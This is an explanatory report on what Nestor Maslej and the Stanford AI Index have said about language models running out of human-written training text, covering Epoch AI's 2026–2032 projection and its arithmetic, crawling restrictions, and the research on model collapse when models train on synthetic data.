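# Nestor Maslej and the AI Index on training data scarcity and synthetic data

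## Who is Nestor Maslej, and what has he said about running out of training data?

Nestor Maslej is a researcher affiliated with Stanford University who edited the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index, Stanford's annual report on trends in artificial intelligence. Those editions and the 2026 edition discuss whether companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will run out of text to train them on. Maslej has also discussed the question in two interviews. He treats a data shortage as a real possibility with uncertain consequences, and he does not predict in either interview that it will halt progress.

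### The AI Index and its editor

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces the Index, which grew out of another Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its steering committee is made up of academics and people from industry. Much of the Index's content comes from other organizations. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the seventh edition, describes the Index as a publication that "tracks, collates, distills, and visualizes" data, and credits many suppliers, including GitHub, LinkedIn and the consultancy McKinsey. Its statistics on AI models come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models. In a collaboration with the Index, Epoch staff produced the 2024 edition's estimates of what it costs to train a leading model.

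The Index relies almost entirely on Epoch for projections of when training text might run out, and HAI has not published its own estimate. The 2024 edition reprints one Epoch projection, the 2026 edition cites a later one, and the dates Maslej gave in a 2025 interview match the later one. The range "2026 to 2032" is a single estimate wherever it appears in these sources, so the repetition does not make it more reliable. Tamay Besiroglu and Jaime Sevilla, both of Epoch, are also listed as contributors to the 2024 chapter that contains the projection.

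Maslej holds degrees from Harvard and Oxford and is a fellow of the Center for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, according to insideHPC's *The Annual Stanford AI Index Reveals a Fast-Changing Industry* (2025). As research manager at Stanford HAI, he ran both the Index and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' AI sectors. A profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Nestor Maslej*, still lists him in that job, but it looks out of date. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) names Sha Sajadieh as lead and editor-in-chief, Loredana Fattorini as research manager, and Maslej as an affiliated researcher. Stanford HAI's staff list, *People of AI Index*, also places him among the affiliated researchers, with the title of research assistant.

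The change of editor affects what can be attributed to Maslej. He contributed to five chapters of the 2026 edition, including the research and development chapter, which discusses training data. But that chapter credits 33 people without identifying who wrote which passage, so its text is evidence of the Index's view but not of his.

### Why larger models need more text

A language model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is split into several. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of general text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical values that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The text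 already contains the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label it. This is why developers can use almost any human writing and have collected so much of it.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour and skills in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Worries about running out of data mostly concern pre-training, which uses most of the human writing.

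Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, its training text and its training compute together, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The three quantities are tied to one another. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Stanford HAI put the figure for Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model of late 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵. That is nearly seven million times the figure for the original Transformer of 2017, the design on which today's language models are based. If a developer gets a hundred times more compute and divides the increase evenly between model size and training data, the model becomes ten times larger and needs ten times as much text.

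Putting everything into a larger model without adding training text works badly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. Besiroglu similarly said in Fortune (2024) that if you hit the limit on data, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

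The supply of text grows slowly. Sevilla, Epoch's director, said in an interview with Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that data on the internet grows by about 7% a year and training sets by 200%. If training sets keep tripling every year, they will eventually outgrow the supply of text, however large it is now. People disagree about when that will happen and whether the tripling will last long enough.

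### Maslej's statements in 2024

The 2024 edition came out on 15 April with a four-page feature titled "Will Models Run Out of Data?". The feature calls the concern "somewhat warranted" and cites Epoch's estimate that developers could use up high-quality language data by 2024. It then discusses synthetic data (text or images generated by an AI model) as a possible solution, and reports research that found limits to it.

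The editors gave the warning little prominence, even though its date was so near. None of the edition's ten main takeaways mentions it, and neither does Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), the article in which Maslej introduced the edition to the public, which covers investment, regulation, training costs and public opinion. Another chapter has an optimistic highlight about AI-generated data, because models were already producing useful specialised data for tasks such as image segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture).

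The press noticed the warning anyway. On 16 April Quach reported that Epoch was already revising the projection, because its researchers had become less sure that only high-quality text was good enough for training. Sevilla now expected public data to last another five or six years.

Maslej discussed the subject on 2 May in an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, published as *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says* (2024). Interviewer Meghan McCarty Carino asked whether there was any evidence that AI systems were hitting a wall. "I wouldn't really say so," Maslej answered, adding that the harder problem was devising tests quickly enough to keep up with the systems. He attributed the progress to scaling. He said a significant paper from about 2020 had shown that language models do much better on a variety of tasks when they get more data, and that Google,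 OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard in that direction with good results.

He did not name the paper, but it is almost certainly the one by Kaplan and colleagues that the 2024 Index links to in its section on parameters. His summary of it is loose. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size and compute as well as data, and they mainly measured error in predicting text rather than performance on tasks. The simplification is fair for a radio audience, but it makes data sound like the only factor in scaling, and so makes a shortage of data sound more serious than the paper alone would justify.

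On whether the returns would ever shrink, Maslej said the evidence suggested that "we still have room to go", and that how much room was "definitely an open question". He cited no study or projection for this judgement, which seems to rest on the steady rise in test scores that the Index records each year.

That forecast has held up well so far. In the same interview, Maslej said that AI still trailed people at competition-level mathematics but would eventually overtake them. The 2026 AI Index reports that a version of Google's Gemini earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Stanford HAI's first takeaway from that edition is that AI capability "is not plateauing". Text may still have been a constraint despite this progress, since models can also improve through better data selection or post-training.

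Running out of data came up later in the conversation, almost by accident, after McCarty Carino asked about reports that models such as GPT-4 were getting worse over time. Maslej first described a study which found that the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had fallen on some tasks and risen on others between March and June 2023. He then turned to synthetic data. The two problems are easily confused because both involve a decline in quality. The first arises when a company changes a product that people already use, and the second when a developer trains a new model on the output of an old one.

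Maslej described a worry in the field that "maybe we might run out of data" one day. He gave no date, although the report he had just edited included one. The transcript doesn't make clear whether he knew that Epoch was about to withdraw that date.

He was more definite about synthetic data. He said research so far suggested that models trained on it do not perform well on a variety of tasks, and that their performance degrades. He was reporting other people's findings, and he left out that they depend heavily on the proportion of real data. In the feature on data, Stanford HAI had described language models that lost variety in their output after training predominantly on synthetic data, and image generators whose pictures got worse over successive rounds when the mix contained too little real data. Neither account is about scores on a range of tasks. A listener could easily have concluded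 that any use of synthetic data harms a model, which is more than the Index had claimed. Maslej's own view was cautious, and he said only that whether developers could rely on synthetic data would become an increasingly important question over the next few years.

### The 2025 interview

Maslej went into more detail a year later, when he discussed the 2025 edition with the newsletter Gradient Flow. The written version, *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*, is labeled a heavily edited excerpt, so it is useful for Maslej's arguments but unreliable for his exact words. It may well come from Lorica's podcast episode with Maslej, *2025 Artificial Intelligence Index*, since Gradient Flow produces that podcast.

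Asked whether AI companies were running out of data, Maslej said researchers projected with 80% confidence that developers would exhaust high-quality, accessible training data between 2026 and 2032. The researchers are not named in the text, but the range is Epoch AI's. Fortune had reported it in June 2024 as a shortage due in "two to eight years", and Epoch AI says its newer results move the likely date from 2024 to 2028.

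The term "high-quality" fits the older projection better than the newer one. Epoch had reached its later dates partly by counting a broader range of public text, as Sevilla had told Quach. After so much editing, it is unclear whether the term is Maslej's or the newsletter's.

He also said the date could change depending on how fast the supply of data grows, how hard the data is to access, and the growing number of websites that restrict crawling. Crawling is the automated copying of web pages, which is how developers gather most of their text. A site's owner can publish instructions telling crawlers to stay out, or can block them. These restrictions reduce the amount of human writing that law-abiding developers can use, so the shortage will arrive sooner if more sites adopt them. Maslej did not estimate how much sooner.

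His account of synthetic data had changed since Marketplace, and he now said its value depended on the use. For a general language model, adding it to the existing data helped very little, and replacing real data with it did noticeable harm. In health and science it had worked remarkably well, possibly because real data is scarce in those fields. Overall, the research indicated that synthetic data can supplement good real data but cannot replace it.

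The change most likely happened because the research had moved on. Looking back at earlier editions, Stanford HAI notes that the 2024 edition cited research in which models collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data, and that the 2025 edition cited newer research in which models did not collapse as long as real data stayed in the training set. Maslej's statements changed in the same way between his two interviews. They are therefore a reliable guide to what the literature showed each spring, but as evidence about synthetic data they are only as strong as the studies behind them.

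In the Gradient Flow interview, Maslej links the looming shortage to the industry's growing interest in alternatives, but he doesn't turn the 2026–2032 range into a prediction about how capable AI will become. He also dwells on the shrinking of models, a trend that might seem to ease the pressure. In May 2022, scoring above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, took a model the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini did it with about 4 billion.

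Maslej drew no conclusion about data from this, and was probably right not to. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but developers often get good results from them by training them on more text per parameter, which is called overtraining. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3-70B was overtrained by a factor of ten, and finds that heavier overtraining would use up the available text sooner.

When Maslej discussed the 2025 edition again that August, on an insideHPC podcast, the advertised topics were jobs, productivity, geopolitics and public trust. The 2026 edition, which he did not lead, has the strongest language on running out of training data, stronger than anything he said in either interview. In it, Stanford HAI repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, now qualified by "under certain assumptions", and adds that leading AI researchers have publicly claimed that the pool of high-quality human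 text is already exhausted, which they call "peak data".

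## When could human-written text for training run out?

In 2025, Maslej gave a range of 2026 to 2032, which matches a June 2024 calculation by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated how much usable public text exists, projected how much the largest training runs will use, and looked for the year when the two amounts meet. The median estimate was 2028.

Human-written text runs out when a single training run uses all of it. Later models can still learn from the same text, but developers can't give them a larger dataset of the same kind.

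### How much text is there?

Epoch began with the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find. It estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the number of pages by the tokens per page gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

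Much web text is not useful for training. Epoch AI's researchers judged from published filtering experiments that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then raised the estimate because developers can train on the same text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and using it three times gives nearly the same number, so only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct text.

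As a check, Epoch also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total so far. The total includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is an upper bound.

The stock grows slowly, by between 0% and 10% a year. An error in this rate would hardly matter, because if the web grew by 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, the extra text would cover only about one more year of growth in training datasets.

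### How fast is demand growing?

Epoch projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. One projection extends the historical growth in dataset size, which was a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest datasets in 2024 typically had 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate they would pass one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) by the end of the decade.

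The other projection starts from compute, since developers have little reason to enlarge a dataset if they can't afford to train on it. With N for parameters and D for tokens, the formula for training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Compute-optimal training is the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and Epoch takes it to be about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives

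C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D², or D = √(C/0.3).

OpenAI and Google never published the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Epoch estimates that training each one took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 13 trillion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3, so the formula gives a figure close to what developers were using at the time. Epoch's compute forecast also allows for limits on electricity, chips and money, and it flattens after about 2030.

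Combining the two gives an 80% chance that the largest training run will use the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, used much the same method but reached a far earlier date. They expected developers to use up high-quality language data in mid-2024 on the historical projection (90% interval: mid-2023 to late 2025) and in early 2024 on the compute projection (early 2023 to early 2025). On the same two projections respectively, low-quality text would last until 2032 or 2040, and images until 2046 or 2039. They rounded the high-quality result to "before 2026" in the article's summary, which may be why Fortune later described it as a forecast for 2026 while others quoted 2024.

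The team called its assumptions unrealistic because they left out any major innovation in data efficiency, and it did not present this as a forecast of stagnation. After polling some of its own staff, the team estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

Their forecast of demand was about right. They had estimated the stock of high-quality text at roughly 10 trillion tokens, and in 2024 Llama 3 and DBRX were both trained on more than that. Training could continue because they had underestimated the supply.

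Epoch AI gives two reasons. In 2022 its researchers assumed that good training data was an even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so the scarcity of curated text limited the total. In 2023 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections. Because web text is much more plentiful, this finding raised Epoch's estimate fivefold.

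Also in 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text several times causes little degradation, which increased the estimate by a further factor of two to five. Together, the two findings raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

The allowance for repetition is the less certain of the two. Each extra pass over the same text helps less than the last, and Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can at most match the effect of 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Epoch capped this multiplier at five because reaching 15 would take a very inefficient number of passes. Developers typically make one to four passes.

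### A worked example

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the estimate. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that Meta's flagship model in the summer of 2024 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and cites Epoch's finding that datasets double about every eight months. (The Index calls the model Llama 3.3, but the one Meta released that summer was Llama 3.1.) Growing from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens is a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings. At eight months each, these would take about 35 months, until mid-2027.

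| Usable stock (trillion tokens) | Doublings from 15 trillion | Months from mid-2024 | Date fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 22 | Spring 2026 |
| 300 | 4.3 | 35 | Mid-2027 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 48 | Mid-2028 |
| 3,100 | 7.7 | 62 | Summer 2029 |

The bottom row uses Epoch's figure for everything people have put online, including private messages, and even that lasts only until 2029. Doubling the stock delays the run-out date by eight months, so a very uncertain estimate of the stock can still produce a fairly narrow range of dates.

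The growth rate matters more. With growth of 2.4 times a year, the rate in Epoch's paper, the same 300 trillion tokens last until late 2027. Starting from 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion moves the date into 2028, Epoch's median year. With growth of about 1.9 times a year, the low end of Epoch's interval, the 300 trillion tokens last until 2029.

### How overtraining brings the date forward

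Compute-optimal training doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so companies with many users often overtrain, using more than the optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times that ratio, and the 405-billion-parameter version on about 37, less than twice the ratio. Epoch AI notes that the largest models tend to be less overtrained because overtraining them costs so much.

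Fivefold overtraining means 100 tokens per parameter, so the formula becomes

C = 6 × (D/100) × D = 0.06 × D².

A developer that overtrains a model by a factor of five uses up any given stock of text with one fifth of the compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the text would run out about a year earlier, in 2027. The factor of five applies to the ratio of training text to model parameters. With the same compute, the overtrained model uses only √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

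Epoch considers fivefold overtraining a reasonable guess for leading models. In its simplified model of developers' profits, overtraining by up to a hundredfold might be profitable, depending on how demand responds to better models. With that much overtraining, the text would have run out in 2025. No developer has disclosed a dataset close to the size this would require.

In its paper, Epoch pairs full use of the stock of text with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, but a run of that size corresponds to 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run on the 300-trillion-token stock needs about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The difference changes the projected date by less than half a year.

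### Has the estimate held up?

Epoch has not redone the full calculation. The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, which keeps the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and puts dataset growth at 2.7 times a year. It concludes that frontier training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially with overtraining. It adds that demand might slow because companies are moving compute towards training models to reason, which needs much less human writing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used an estimated tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions more in the process. None of the research from April to November 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page re-estimates the stock of text.

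Outsiders can no longer directly check how much training data AI developers use. If training datasets double in size every eight months, they would reach about 200 trillion tokens by December 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models.

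Training compute provides an indirect check. OpenAI used nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10²⁷, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to a New York Times figure cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A compute-optimal run of that size would use 58 trillion tokens, and one overtrained fivefold would use about 130 trillion. Both are well below the full stock of 300 trillion, and OpenAI would have used even fewer tokens if much of the compute went into reinforcement learning. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a compute-optimal run would reach the full stock in about two years and an overtrained one in about one. That would be 2027 or 2028, close to Epoch's projection, but this estimate relies on a second-hand figure and a guess about how OpenAI trains its models.

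All of this concerns only text. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counts images, video and audio, and estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030.

### How the AI Index reported the projections

Stanford HAI correctly copied Epoch's 2022 dates and intervals into a table in the 2024 edition, but left out how little confidence the forecasters had in them, including the 20% estimate and the forecasters' description of their own assumptions. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo wrote in The Information that high-quality data would probably run out "sometime this year" and that language models might soon hit a limit in quality.

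The Index also lagged behind the research. The papers by Penedo and Muennighoff had been public for most of a year when the edition came out. The next day, Sevilla gave Quach, who was writing for Semafor, an estimate of "five or six years". That implied 2029 or 2030, slightly later than the median Epoch published in June. Sevilla had contributed to the chapter with the old dates, so the editors could have learned of the newer estimate by asking Sevilla.

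In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that the new projections "differ slightly" from the old ones. This understates the change, because the estimated stock of text is thirty times larger and the median projected date for running out is four years later. Stanford HAI did open the same passage by writing that data may last longer than expected, and it accurately explained both reasons for the change.

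That edition contains two other errors. Stanford HAI presents the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web and the 3,100 trillion of the whole web as Epoch's "total effective stock", but these are the raw figures, before any adjustment for quality or repetition. It also writes that growth in dataset sizes depends on how many people contribute content to the internet. In Epoch's model, the number of internet users affects the supply of text, while developers decide how large their datasets are.

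The 2026 edition is worded more carefully. Stanford HAI mentions assumptions, calls the range "one set of projections", and says the date "could" fall within it. But the editors don't name the assumptions, and they dropped the 80% probability, so a reader can't tell how likely Epoch thought the range was. They also cite the 2024 work rather than the September 2025 update.

### Has the text already run out?

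Stanford HAI doesn't name the researchers behind the claim of "peak data". The best-known versions came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached peak data, because there is only one internet. A month later, Musk said that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training during 2024. Neither gave a token count. Both may know things about private datasets that Epoch doesn't, but there is no way to check.

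By Epoch AI's estimates, a 15-trillion-token dataset was 5% of the effective stock in 2024. The two positions are closer than this makes them seem, because they differ mostly over which text is worth training on. Epoch cites experiments in which Max Marion and colleagues got their best results from about a tenth of the text in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers rely on. Adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best tenth. Epoch puts Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, so the best tenth is 13 trillion, less than Meta used for Llama 3. By that strict standard, the good and easily available text did run out in 2024. Epoch gets a much larger number by counting pages outside the archive, accepting up to 40% of what it finds, and allowing for text to be repeated in training. It acknowledges that there is no standard measure of quality.

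### Crawling restrictions and licensing deals

Epoch's estimate of the stock includes text that developers may not be allowed to use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the rules of 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In one year, new instructions to crawlers restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and at least 28% of the content from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

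In the worked example, losing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by less than a month, losing 28% by about four months, and losing 45% by about seven. These figures assume that the lost text is of average quality, which is doubtful if the best-maintained sites are the most likely to close.

Licensing deals partly reverse these losses. Quach reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had signed agreements with platforms and publishers worth millions of dollars a year. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles, and Meta was reportedly in talks with news organizations by mid-2025. Much of this text was already on the indexed web, so Epoch had counted it. The deals make the text lawful to use or easier to get, but they don't add much to the total.

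Epoch AI estimates that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, and that using all of it would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The researchers think developers are unlikely to use it, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy and because rival companies control the data. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale. Epoch calculates that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

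Developers have also started buying printed books. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk") described single orders of 1,000 to one million books, and booksellers whose sales had risen fivefold within months. At 100,000 words each, a million books come to about 130 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the effective stock. Such purchases make sense for the quality of the writing, but they won't noticeably change the date when human-written text runs out.

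## Do models get worse when they train on the output of other models?

Models get worse if each new one trains only on the previous one's output, a decline usually called model collapse. If developers keep the original human-made data and add synthetic data to it, the decline is much slower, and in some experiments it doesn't happen. Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse, which helps explain why the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index differ in their conclusions about it.

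### How collapse works

Model collapse can happen even without a neural network, such as when you draw 100 random samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, and keep repeating the last two steps.

The standard maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n samples. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation:

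expected variance after t generations = 0.99ᵗ × original variance.

After 100 generations, 37% of the original variance remains on average. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average.

Rare values disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre of the curve doesn't move, the share of samples more than one original standard deviation from the centre drops from 32% to 10%. The share more than three away drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. In practice the centre also drifts, because each fit places it slightly off and the error carries over to the next generation.

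Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in the estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. But Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The median run loses about 1% of its variance per generation instead of 2%, while increasingly rare runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

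Words can vanish in the same way. A word that makes up a millionth of a text has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a million-word sample, and if it doesn't appear, a model that only counts words will never produce it again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows mathematically that, in simple models like this one, the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Common words therefore last a very long time, while a word that occurs only once or twice may disappear within a few generations, however large the text is.

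### The studies behind the 2024 Index

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) coined the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little.

The first experiments used simple models. A mixture of two bell curves, refitted each generation to 1,000 samples from the previous one, had lost its original shape by generation 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. Variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, started with pictures of digits, and by generation 20 their output looked like a blend of all the digits.

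For the language test, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the generated text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Over nine generations without the original data, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

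In a second set of runs, Shumailov and colleagues also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data and reported only minor degradation. Their chart of these runs covers perplexities from about 32 to 42, compared with 35 to 60 for the runs without original data. The 2024 Index doesn't mention the 10% runs, although they are more like the situation of developers who keep their old data.

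The language experiment is weak evidence about pre-training because the team fine-tuned an existing model in every generation instead of training one from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. Even the runs "without original data" used some, because every generation wrote continuations of real Wikipedia passages. On the other hand, the team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and probably removed some rare phrasing by itself. The version published in Nature, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), has the same language experiment and a more general proof for bell curves.

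Stanford HAI also misread one of the charts it reprinted. It wrote in a footnote in the 2024 edition that models with a higher "generation density" produce a wider range of outputs. But the chart shows probability density, so a taller peak means that outputs are bunched more tightly around the average.

The second study, by Alemohammad and colleagues, first appeared in 2023 and dealt with images. The team trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They compared three loops:

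- In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trained only on generated images.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trained on generated images and the same fixed set of real ones.
- In the fresh data loop, each model trained on generated images and a new set of real ones.

Without real training data, both quality and variety fell. Cross-hatched marks spread over the faces, and the digits were illegible by generation 10. The team also tried favouring the best-looking images, as people do when they choose which pictures to post. That preserved quality but made variety fall faster, until the model drew nearly the same ten digits every time. Keeping a fixed set of real images slowed the decline but did not stop it.

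Fresh real data could stop models from getting worse. In one test, each generation of the digit model trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 generated ones, and the error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the result, but too much made it worse.

The 2024 Index says the study "examines two types of training processes", but it leaves out a third, the fresh data loop, which Alemohammad and colleagues considered closest to collecting data from the web. The Index also attributes the hatched faces to models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images, when they came from the loop with no real images. Both mistakes make mixed data look more harmful than the study found. Still, the fresh data loop is only partly reassuring, because it needs enough new human-made data in every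 generation, and the stock of human text grows slowly.

### Replacing data or adding to it

When Shumailov and colleagues repeated their bell-curve test with all the data from earlier generations kept in a pool, the fitted curves drifted much less. They treated the remaining drift as a weaker form of the same problem. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made the effect of keeping earlier data the main question of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that synthetic data will accumulate alongside human data because existing data stays on the internet after a model is trained.

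The team trained four small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size. In the replace setting, the next model trained only on that new dataset. In the accumulate setting, it trained on the original stories plus all the data generated since. The team trained every model from scratch, so this experiment is closer to pre-training than the OPT-125m experiment.

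Over five rounds, test loss rose in every model when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell in every model when the new data was added to it. Since adding data also made the training sets larger, the team ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but included no original stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data did not fully explain the difference.

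The experiment's "real" data was already synthetic, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories. The stories are also at a kindergarten reading level, so the experiment shows little about whether a large model would keep its knowledge of rare facts.

The team also worked out the accumulate case exactly for linear regression, building on a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues for the replace case. Each round fits a linear model with d inputs to T data points, then uses it to generate new values with random noise of variance σ². After n rounds, the expected test error is

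replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The first part is the error after one round, when the model has seen only real data. Under replacement, each round adds the same amount again. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, and the added error shrinks with the square of that share, to 1/i² of the first-round error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first-round error. The table gives the error as a multiple of its first-round value and includes the control in which the synthetic dataset grows but the real data is gone.

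| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded in this model, but the synthetic data does not reduce it. A developer who stopped after the first round would have a lower error than one who continued, and five times as much real data would cut the error to about a fifth. The language models did better, perhaps because their growing datasets also gave them more training steps.

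The results for images were less encouraging. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained autoencoders on photographs of celebrities, and error kept rising even when they added synthetic images to the real ones, although much more slowly than when synthetic images replaced the real ones. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories.

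This paper changed the Index's conclusion. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that collapse "does not occur" when developers add synthetic data to real data. The accompanying chart shows only the language models, and the text doesn't mention the celebrity faces. Stanford HAI's later account oversimplifies the change, because the 2024 edition had also reported that image quality declined when the training data still included real data.

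In May 2024, Maslej said that models trained on synthetic data degrade. That fits the results for models trained on synthetic data in place of earlier data, but not the results for language models trained on accumulating data, which the team had described a month earlier.

### Eight definitions of collapse

In the 2025 paper *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it by a model's error on real data, which rises catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit, depending on the definition. Four define it by the range of the model's output, which may lose variance, lose or blur whole categories, lose rare cases, or gain things that never occur in real data. The last defines it as a change in the scaling laws, so that additional data improves a model less than it used to.

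Researchers can agree about a result but disagree about whether it shows collapse. In the StyleGAN2 runs that kept real photographs, the distance from real images roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only a rise without limit and cited the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

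The bell curve is just as ambiguous. With the unbiased variance estimate, which divides by 99, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit because the centre keeps wandering. With maximum likelihood, which divides by 100, the expected squared distance levels off at twice the original variance. The fitted curve's variance vanishes in both cases, so the choice of divisor changes the verdict under a definition based on distance but not under one based on vanishing variance.

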